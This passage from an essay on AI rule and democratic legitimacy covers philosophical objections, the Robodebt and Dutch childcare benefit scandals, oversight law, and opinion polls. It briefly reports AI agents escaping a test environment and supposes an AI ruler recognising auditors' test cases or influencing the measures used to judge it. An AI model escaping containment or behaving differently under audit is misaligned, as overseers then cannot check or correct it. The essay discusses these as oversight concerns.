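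The claim that the system would act on what it knows is currently the weakest in practice. Its developers would have to be sure that it pursued the public's good when nobody could check, and in July 2026 OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents inside a test environment. That could change, but the more lasting dispute is whether deciding well gives anyone the right to decide for other people.

### "What makes you boss?"

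Like Dahl, the philosopher David Estlund compares political experts to doctors, whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from medical knowledge. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that knowing best gives someone the right to rule.

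Estlund's strongest example is religious. Suppose Catholic doctrine is true. If knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, Catholics could force their doctrine on everybody else, including people who sincerely doubt it. Nearly everyone rejects that, whatever they think of the doctrine. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument. Replacing them with an AI system doesn't obviously improve it either.

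Estlund thinks the case for a government's authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He doesn't require everyone to accept the government, because then a Nazi could veto any government. He leaves the exact boundary of "reasonable" unsettled. This is the weakness in his theory, because a supporter of AI rule could say that people who distrust a proven system are unreasonable.

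Estlund also thinks that democracy needs to make fairly good decisions. If its only merit were fairness, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, which would be just as fair and cheaper. People object to this because they expect discussion and voting to do better than chance. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. Trials have authority partly because they tend to reach the right verdict, so a jailer should not free a prisoner merely because he thinks the jury got it wrong. Democracy only has to be the most accurate procedure that all reasonable people can accept, even though a more accurate one may exist. An AI system that made more accurate decisions than parliament would not, for that reason alone, take away parliament's authority.

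Caplan replied that a majority bosses people around as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed, and wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he had not meant his question rhetorically, because some bosses can answer it satisfactorily. A majority can at least answer that everyone's vote counted equally.

Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a cleverer reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He claims that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that expertise entitles anyone to rule. Similarly, a defendant can object to jurors who slept through the trial. This helps the case for AI only if people count as incompetent whenever something better exists, and a jury doesn't become incompetent because a cleverer one exists. However, standards of competence do rise. Surgeons in 1840 operated with unwashed hands, and one who did so today would lose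 the right to practise. A parliament that ignored excellent AI forecasts might eventually fail Brennan's test too, but the remedy would be to make it consider the forecasts, not to let AI rule.

AI rule avoids some objections to rule by human experts. Estlund argued that citizens could reasonably suspect highly educated people of sharing a hidden bias, since those people have often shared a class, race or religion. An AI system belongs to no class of citizens, although it learns from text that particular people wrote and companies selected. Giving educated people extra votes also insults everyone else, whereas AI rule would subordinate all citizens equally, except perhaps the people who built the system.

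For such reasons, *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI rule. It objects instead that any epistocracy would give a people too little opportunity to achieve anything morally worthwhile together. For example, if a machine had abolished slavery by decree, there would have been no abolitionist movement for anyone to be proud of. That would have been a real loss, but the people freed by the decree would surely not have wanted to wait for a movement. The objection is therefore stronger against AI rule that is only slightly better than democracy than against AI rule that prevents great wrongs.

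### Government that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to government by algorithm. He is less concerned with machines seizing power than with tax offices and courts gradually coming to rely on software. He separates the privacy complaint that such systems gather data in secret from the complaint that nobody can understand how they reach their results, which he calls opacity. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for both.

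Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. The software puts each new item on whichever shelf has space, so books may sit beside toasters. This wastes less room than sorting goods by type, but no worker can find anything without the software. The workers know what the system is for but can't follow what it does, and he fears that citizens could end up in the same position with their governments.

Danaher thinks taxpayers should be able to examine the factors that the tax office's software uses to find likely evaders, though not every line of code. The state is going to coerce these people, and treating them as equals requires more than telling them what the software is for. This access is difficult to arrange, because companies guard their software as a trade secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers themselves struggle to explain, and each program interacts with many others.

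One response is to resist such systems by refusing or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since they are already everywhere, and doubts even more that it is desirable. Software that catches tax evaders raises money for hospitals. Automation may also be fairer. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argued that it can protect minorities from prejudiced officials and suspected that some of the unease about it comes from a majority that benefits from the prejudice. But Danaher adds that programmers can build the same prejudice into the software.

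The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding some way for people to go on understanding them. Danaher considers these proposals:

- **Human review.** The reviewers can't assess a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, citizens have to trust the experts, and the result is epistocracy.
- **Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking.** These might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but not the gap between people and software that processes billions of records.
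- **Citizens recording officials**, as officials record them. Cameras collect evidence, but they don't explain an algorithm.
- **A personal AI assistant for everyone.** Companies and governments would still have more data and would build the assistants, and people might simply do as their assistants told them.

Danaher used chess to support his doubts about AI assistants. The teams of people and computers that Harari described did best when the person deferred to the machine, and they have lost their advantage, which makes Danaher's doubts look better founded. He thought the most promising course might be to combine legal limits on opaque systems with some way of improving people's understanding, but he was not optimistic.

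Danaher's standard is demanding. Citizens already rely on accountants and lawyers to explain their country's tax code, which very few of them understand. Danaher replies that this dependence is a compromise, not something to value. That seems right, but it also suggests that algorithms worsen an old problem, and that opacity doesn't always make a government illegitimate.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) develops this criticism, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the duties rulers owe them. Juries deliberate in secret, for instance, and nobody thinks this makes their verdicts illegitimate. If a city won't explain why it stopped a man's housing benefit, he loses the chance to prepare an appeal, and losing that chance is what wrongs him. Volkov also argues that algorithms don't seem to have duties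 in the way officials do, so the standards philosophers use to judge human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

Volkov is persuasive about opacity. The point about duties matters less in the cases that worry Danaher, because the city owes the man an explanation whether a clerk or a program did the calculation. It would matter a great deal if an AI system governed with no officials above it, because citizens would then have a ruler that owed them nothing. That looks like a good reason to deny that it had the right to rule.

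### What, how and who

The philosopher Seth Lazar focuses on the power that people exercise through AI and, increasingly, the power that AI systems may exercise themselves. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that any power over others needs justifying, even when it does them good, because it can limit their freedom, make them unequal and stop them from shaping their society together. He sets three tests. Substantive justification concerns what the power achieves. Procedural legitimacy concerns how its holders use it, including whether they treat like cases alike, give reasons and allow challenges. Proper authority concerns who holds it.

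Lazar's example is the smartphone apps that warned people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. A central database would have helped the health workers who were tracing infections by hand, but it would have given users less privacy. Apple and Google, which control the software on nearly all phones, supported only a decentralised design that protected privacy but couldn't help those workers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the two companies made a choice that public health authorities in a democracy should have made.

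A very capable AI ruler might do well on substantive justification. It might also do better than human caseworkers on some parts of procedure, since it could apply one rule consistently and answer questions at any hour. Lazar thinks the most complex models may be unable to give the kind of explanation that legitimate procedure requires, though that may depend on the state of the technology. Greater intelligence would not give an AI proper authority, which has to come from the people it governs, but those people could grant it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar holds that algorithms can properly govern if they meet all three tests.

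*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) proposes a way to grant AI the right to rule. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri objects that a private company wrote the list, and wants citizens to draft one through public hearings and assemblies. Developers would then have to train every leading model in the country on it. This would give the public a say over the principles, though not over whether a model applied them properly in a given case.

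### Can one person insist on a human being?

People who have no say over a system might still want a human to decide their case. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The experience of Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, helps explain the appeal of such a right. She lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

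In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looks for a principle that would justify such a right in general and doesn't find one. Machines are often more accurate. A study Huq cites found that using software to decide which defendants to release in domestic violence cases could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20 to 10 percent. Flint's residents had been right about their water, but community pressure led the city to drop software that was good at finding dangerous pipes, and the people who then made the choices found far fewer. Huq also doesn't think the law values personal participation for its own sake, since most criminal defendants speak through lawyers. Huq rejects arguments that machines can't give reasons or treat people as individuals, and arguments based on their wider effects on society.

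Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. A well-calibrated score matches what happens, so of every 100 claimants given a 30 percent chance of fraud, about 30 should turn out to have committed it. The city could check this, but it would still have to decide whether a 30 percent chance is enough to stop somebody's rent money, which is the same kind of choice as the one between lives and schooling. Huq also notes that when groups differ, no tool can equalise every measure of wrongful suspicion between them, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

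Huq thought software that predicts from past cases was a poor fit for moral questions. Language models can now write moral reasons, so the limits Huq found in the technology have weakened, but a well-written reason doesn't settle who should choose the threshold.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* welcomes Huq's conclusion and suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually demand decisions made by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the European right has failed to make decisions accurate or protect people's dignity, but concludes instead that the law should find ways to support human agency besides putting a person in the loop. Taylor's case supports this, because she needed somebody with the time and power to correct a mistake, and the history of automated welfare shows that an official's signature doesn't guarantee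 either.

### Advice that doesn't bind

AI might also help people govern themselves by showing them what they think as a group. Platforms such as Polis ask participants to write statements and rate each other's. Software then looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree, and language models can now write such statements too.

Software that reports what a town wants can give different answers depending on how it combines residents' opinions. Suppose a town has two camps, with 60 and 40 percent of the residents. A proposed bypass has the support of 90 percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller, or 58 percent overall. A night-time ban on lorries has the support of 55 percent of the larger camp and 50 percent of the smaller, or 53 percent overall. The software will report that the town wants the bypass if it counts heads, but the ban if it looks for agreement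 between the camps.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, conclude that there is no single will of the people that a better instrument could measure. They recommend using the results of AI-facilitated judgements as a compass that helps people see where they might go, and warn against making them binding. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one chosen voter and then decides who should run the country.

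But advice can become binding in practice without any change in the law. A councillor needs some courage to vote against a machine's account of "what the town wants", as a caseworker does to overrule a risk score. Revel and Pénigaud do worry about over-reliance. Publishing both results, one for the bypass and one for the ban, would be a partial remedy, because councillors would have to choose between them and defend their choice.

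### Could a people vote to be ruled by AI?

A patient's consent gives a doctor the right to operate, but a referendum may not give an AI system the right to rule in the same way, because a majority can't consent for the minority. Surveys may show how many people like the idea of AI rule, but liking an arrangement is different from consenting to it. Ordinary elections also bind the losers, who have a reason to accept the result because they can try again next time. A permanent transfer of power would take that reason away from them and from everyone born later.

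In December 1851 French voters approved Louis-Napoleon's seizure of power, and a year later they approved making him emperor. They had no comparable way to vote him out, and he ruled until the Prussians captured him in 1870. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a people that votes to give up its right to vote permanently, since it also gives up its children's right.

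AI's supporters could also draw on Estlund's view that a government can have authority over people who never consented, if it would have been wrong for them to refuse. It would be wrong, for example, to refuse to accept fair criminal courts. Supporters could say it would be just as wrong to refuse an AI ruler that prevented thousands of deaths. But Estlund's argument requires a system whose value all reasonable people can recognise, and they can reasonably doubt an AI ruler as long as they can't check its work.

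An AI given limited and reversible power would have a much better claim to rule. Rost examines an arrangement in which a superintelligent system would have authority over one specified matter, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and it would end unless they regularly renewed it. Even assuming, as Rost does, that the system at least tries to do its job, the arrangement fails four of Rost's six tests because of its structure. Citizens couldn't assess the system's reasons, nothing would stop it from interfering with them even if it never did, its responsibilities would tend to grow, and everything would depend on a single system.

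Elected politicians let central bankers set interest rates, though they may not follow all of the bankers' reasoning. They can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers in public and replace them, so one check can make up for another. Rost argues that all these checks would weaken together if overseers could no longer judge an AI system's performance. Even the system's record might not help, because a system powerful enough to reshape the economy would leave nothing to compare its results with, and it could influence the measures by which people judged it.

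The tests come from democratic theory, so it is unsurprising that a superhuman ruler fails them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so not everything fails. The step from superhuman ability to reasoning that people can't follow is a bigger weakness. Rost distinguishes systems that people can't yet see into from systems whose reasoning no human mind could grasp, and expects a superintelligent ruler to be the second kind. But an answer can be hard to find and easy to check. Perhaps nobody would have thought of ventilating the classrooms, yet anyone can compare 900 lives and 10,000 pupil-years with the alternative. A law could limit an AI system to decisions that it can justify in this way, though the public would lose any extra benefit from decisions that it can't.

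Reversing the vote would be the hardest part. Power can pass to the system in small steps, as lawmakers give it more to do after seeing it succeed, or as it acts first in an emergency and gets approval afterwards. If a parliament handed over 5 percent of its remaining decisions each year, it would keep only 36 percent of its original decisions after twenty years (0.95^20), even though each step was a free and lawful choice.

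Rome managed to give dictators nearly unlimited power for up to six months and get it back. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Many other Romans could have fought him if he had tried to keep power, and he had a farm to return to.

A rule that ends an AI system's authority unless voters renew it is safer than one that continues it unless they object, because doing nothing then returns power to people. But if no one remembers how to do the work without the system, voters may renew it every time out of fear. To keep the option of ending it, a country would have to keep paying officials to govern without the system and let them practise, even in years when the system did the job better. In the housing case, the council could run the office by hand for a month each year.

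## What has happened where governments automated decisions about citizens?

Governments have long automated decisions about welfare, and Australia and the Netherlands have investigated their worst failures in doing so in unusual detail. Both countries had elections, courts, a free press and an ombudsman throughout, so their experience shows how well such checks work when a government makes the same mistake many thousands of times.

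### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had earned more than they declared while drawing benefits. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software took a person's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared that average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove the average wrong. Those who couldn't, or who never answered, got a demand for repayment.

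Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The software spreads her income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified benefit rule that pays A$600 a fortnight and deducts 50 cents for each dollar earned, she gets a bill for A$6,500 (13 × A$500) although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but she claimed no benefits then, so the errors don't cancel out.

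Her situation was normal. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that only about 5 percent of people with earnings on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, had a stable income across the year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about the error in 2017, recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

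The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at a total of at least A$1.763 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money she says he didn't owe.

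In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with social security law, but the paper that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing that paper. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, then concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

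Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members also ruled against averaging many times. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, and each one settled a single person's case, so the department could cancel that person's debt and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. In 2019 it also cancelled the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had sued in the Federal Court, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. That September, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that parts of the scheme were unlawful. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, won in November. The government stopped relying on averages alone the same month, about five years after its lawyers first raised the problem.

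The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. After an appeal, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the debts it had wrongly claimed.

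Robodebt applied a fixed rule that officials had written, not AI. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, called it "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" in Bushell-Embling's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (2023). So it is not evidence that AI makes bad decisions. If the officials in charge had wanted the right answer, a capable AI system might well have noticed the missing payslips and asked the woman's employer for them.

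Mistakes may be harder to find in AI systems than they were in Robodebt. Anyone could show what was wrong with Robodebt using simple arithmetic, yet it still took years to stop. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023) notes that it took Senate hearings, court cases and a royal commission to work out the details, and warns that people may never learn the reasoning behind an AI system's decisions. The commission also worried that more sophisticated systems could do more damage, faster, and make the cause harder for investigators to find, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

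### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents an advance towards childcare and took it back if they turned out not to qualify. For years it interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a €200 contribution might have to repay all of it. From 2012 the office treated parents who had filled in documents incorrectly as fraudsters, regarded dual nationality as suspicious, and stopped payments without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

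The Dutch system did use machine learning. From 2013, software trained on past cases gave applications a risk score based partly on nationality. Officials then examined the applications that scored highest, a human check that Robodebt lacked. The software only chose whom to investigate. Officials, applying a harsh reading of the law, imposed ruinous debts over a missing document.

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, but this figure doesn't show how many were removed because of the accusations.

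A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought for a group of parents from 2014. The national ombudsman called for compensation in 2017, but the tax office still resisted. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. Bill Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with Robodebt, for which no minister had been sanctioned at the time. But Dutch voters made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest again in March 2021, and Rutte formed the next government.

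A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed all three branches of government. Parliament had passed bad laws, the administration had acted unlawfully, and the courts had failed to protect people. Members of parliament and journalists had also pushed for the tough fraud policy. The committee thought the causes were still present and warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

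Compensating the victims became another large administrative operation with its own errors. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, who receive at least €30,000 each, and had spent about €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About a third of them, 14,805 parents, were not recognised in a quick first check and were accepted only after a fuller assessment. Judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

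### What the newer systems decide

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. Rama said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the legal power went to him rather than to the AI system. Automating tenders can also shift corruption from the officials who pick the winners to the people who write the software's criteria. In December 2025 prosecutors accused senior staff of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders.

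The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write its laws. The cabinet approved an office that would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so that software could track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. Officials expected lawmaking to become up to 70 percent faster. The rulers still approve each law and the national council is only advisory, so the plan takes little power from elected legislators, though a similar plan might take more in a democracy. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and a councillor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors could have rejected the text, but drafting a law determines which options lawmakers see, which is part of what Dahl meant by control of the agenda. A legislature that receives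 hundreds of machine-written clauses a week may have no time to look for other options.

In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that President Trump created, used a language model to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and reported that the model was given only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes produced made-up contract values. Veterans Affairs replied that its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any. Officials therefore formally made the decisions, but the model's output determined which contracts they had to justify keeping.

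In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, but Medicare pays the companies a share of what it saves, which gives them a reason to favour refusals. Dutch officials had a similar incentive. The 2024 inquiry found that the money recovered from parents encouraged the government to look for fraud even where there was none.

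In Britain, ministers announced in 2025 that a tool called Consult would sort the public's replies to government consultations into themes. Its first live use covered about 2,000 replies on cosmetic procedures in Scotland, and officials checked its work. Consult makes no decisions about anyone, but a minister who reads only the themes will miss any objection the tool leaves out. Software that scores benefit claims affects people more directly. According to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024, about 200,000 British housing benefit claimants were investigated over three years because of wrong risk scores. The software didn't stop their payments, but they had to send in their documents again and wait.

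The clearest case of software making the decision is again in Australia. Since November 2025, human assessors have visited older people and recorded their needs, and a tool has then set the level of funding. The assessors can't override it, even when somebody's health has declined and the tool assigns less support than before. The health department has received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate has voted to restore the assessors' judgment, but the lower house has not yet agreed. A bill on disability support, which Parliament debated in June 2026, would let computers make decisions that involve discretion and would remove the usual internal review for automated ones. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher warned against the bill on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS,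 2026).

New Zealand's new law sets a different limit and will automate only straightforward welfare decisions that need no discretion, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). This is sensible, but Robodebt could have passed the same test, since dividing annual income by 26 needs no discretion. Officials had already used their discretion when they chose that method, which affected 433,000 people.

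### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a human will check the decisions. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in 2022 and concluded that people mostly can't do this. He also argued that the promise does harm because it gives officials an excuse to adopt faulty tools. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his proposal for "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight". Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then reject the plan before anyone used the algorithm.

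Green's case rests partly on experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which online volunteers predicted how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Volunteers who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't tell when it was wrong. The volunteers weren't judges, but field evidence sometimes looks similar. When Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, clerks changed its result in fewer than one case in a hundred.

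Other studies reflect better on officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Members of the public in an earlier round had followed advice more when it matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants didn't, perhaps because the childcare scandal had just made them alert to discrimination. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child welfare tool display wrong risk scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones.

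The Allegheny staff had taken the phone call and could look up the family's history, so they had their own information to compare with the score. A clerk who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. This suggests that Green is right about most reviewers in their present jobs, but that the problem is partly how those jobs are set up.

Even good reviewers become less useful as software improves. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 10 percent wrong. Reviewers who check every claim, catch 40 percent of the errors and mistakenly overturn 3 percent of the correct decisions will fix 400 cases and spoil 270. If a better system gets only 5 percent wrong, the same reviewers will fix 200 cases and spoil 285, so the review does more harm than good. If they instead check only the 600 claims that are appealed, half of which were wrongly decided, they will fix 120 and spoil 9. A right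 to appeal therefore remains useful longer than universal checking as systems improve, provided that people who have been wronged know it and are able to appeal, but many of Robodebt's victims were unable to.

### What European law requires

The EU's right to a human decision, in Article 22 of its data protection regulation, has exceptions for consent, contracts and cases that national law authorises. Because the right applies only when a decision is "solely" automated, an agency might also escape it by having a clerk sign each letter. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's credit. It ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow could count too. In 2025 the court added that people can demand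 an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. Britain, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, loosened its version the same year.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. The builders must ensure that someone can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Green's evidence suggests that awareness won't be enough, since his volunteers couldn't recognise the errors they needed to resist.

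The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so Article 14 would cover the Dutch risk model but not a European version of Robodebt. Article 22 might cover that version, unless a national law had authorised it.

### Going to court

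The legal scholar Sonia Katyal, in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should review AI decisions for the same reason they review some laws. American courts usually defer to legislatures, but they look harder when a law burdens a minority that the political process has shut out, an idea that the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely developed into a theory in 1980. Katyal says that a group missing from the training data, or included mainly as a target of past suspicion, has no more influence over the model than an excluded minority has over a legislature. She concludes that someone independent of the system should represent that group's interests.

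Katyal describes two American cases in which people successfully challenged automated decisions. In Houston, teachers challenged a company's secret formula for rating their performance. Experts who saw the code concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the judge held that the proper remedy for such a secret system was to overturn the policy. In West Virginia, a contractor's algorithm cut a disabled woman's care funding from $130,000 to $72,000, leaving her unable to stay in her family home. The judge found that nobody had told her what factors the algorithm used. Both courts could act without deciding whether the algorithms were accurate, because the government had failed to explain them.

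In 2020, a court in The Hague similarly stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined government databases to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI protected privacy too little and that outsiders could not check how the system worked. The campaign groups that brought the case did not have to identify anyone wrongly flagged by SyRI.

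Katyal's argument has a weakness, since it relies on judges who are willing to scrutinise government decisions. Dutch administrative courts knew that the childcare rules were hurting families and still upheld them for years. Lawsuits also need funding, and the judge in the Robodebt class action doubted that it would have gone ahead if the law firm had insisted on a guaranteed fee. Katyal would add independent bodies, partly modelled on the impact assessments that EU data law requires. This is a poor model because the organisation that wants to use the data writes its own assessment.

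### Finding the next mistake

Journalists and members of parliament did most to expose the Dutch scandal, and they needed documents and officials willing to talk. In Australia, the royal commission could force people to testify, but a new government set it up only after the scheme had ended. These checks depend on people inside the administration who know what is happening, and an office that hands its casework to software has fewer of them who could talk or testify.

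Audits failed in Australia because the ombudsman relied on what officials chose to show. An auditor with access to the software could have entered the case of the woman who worked for half the year and seen the false debt within minutes. This kind of test could work even on a very capable system, because nobody has to understand how the system reasons. But a test reveals only the errors that someone thought to look for, and a system that could recognise an auditor's cases might treat them differently from real ones. Auditors would therefore need to mix test cases in with ordinary claims and check a random sample of real decisions by hand. These limits also make Van den Hengel's evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry too hopeful. He says in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that a machine, unlike a person, will give a true answer about how biased it is.

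Auditing a system also requires knowing that it exists. Australia's information commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), by Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, examines how citizens would find out about a hypothetical flawed successor to the scheme.

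The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create that framework because it still didn't exist (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026).

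## Do citizens want AI to take over their part in politics?

Australia and the Netherlands did not hold votes on whether software should help decide whom to pursue for benefit debts. But pollsters have asked people for years whether they would like AI to replace their politicians. In Germany, three surveys have found support of about 45, 15 and 10 percent. Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions.

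### What the polls asked

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports on a January 2019 poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries by IE University in Spain. A quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians guide decisions about governing their country. Diego Rubio, who ran the university centre behind the poll, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of politicians.

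In 2021 the university asked whether people favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Approval ranged from about 45 percent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 percent in Spain. But König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics*, points out that the question combines two proposals. Someone who is fed up with parliament and wants a smaller one could say yes without much enthusiasm for the AI.

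König asked 1,115 Germans to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine paperwork, through advising ministries and members of parliament, to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint. About one in ten respondents gave replacing politicians a score of three or more.

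König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted, expecting those who favoured government by experts to welcome AI, but they didn't. Support for replacing politicians with AI was higher among people who thought any method of government was fine if it gave the public what it wanted, and lower among those who valued argument between competing views. König did the survey before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, so some of these links may have changed.

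In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in Britain and Japan how far they would support two uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5. "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan, and nearly four in five British respondents gave it the lowest possible score.

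Those averages cover 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. Pickering and colleagues left out everyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know", which removed a quarter of the British sample. The word "robots" may also have put people off. Still, the gap between support for AI that helps politicians and support for AI that replaces them is large in Britain, and it is in the same direction in Japan and in König's German survey. The order of people's preferences varies much less from survey to survey than the level of support.

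Rubio's explanation fits the newer data badly. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI help members of parliament, and in Japan they were also more willing to let AI replace those members. Mistrust of politicians in general doesn't seem to make people want AI instead.

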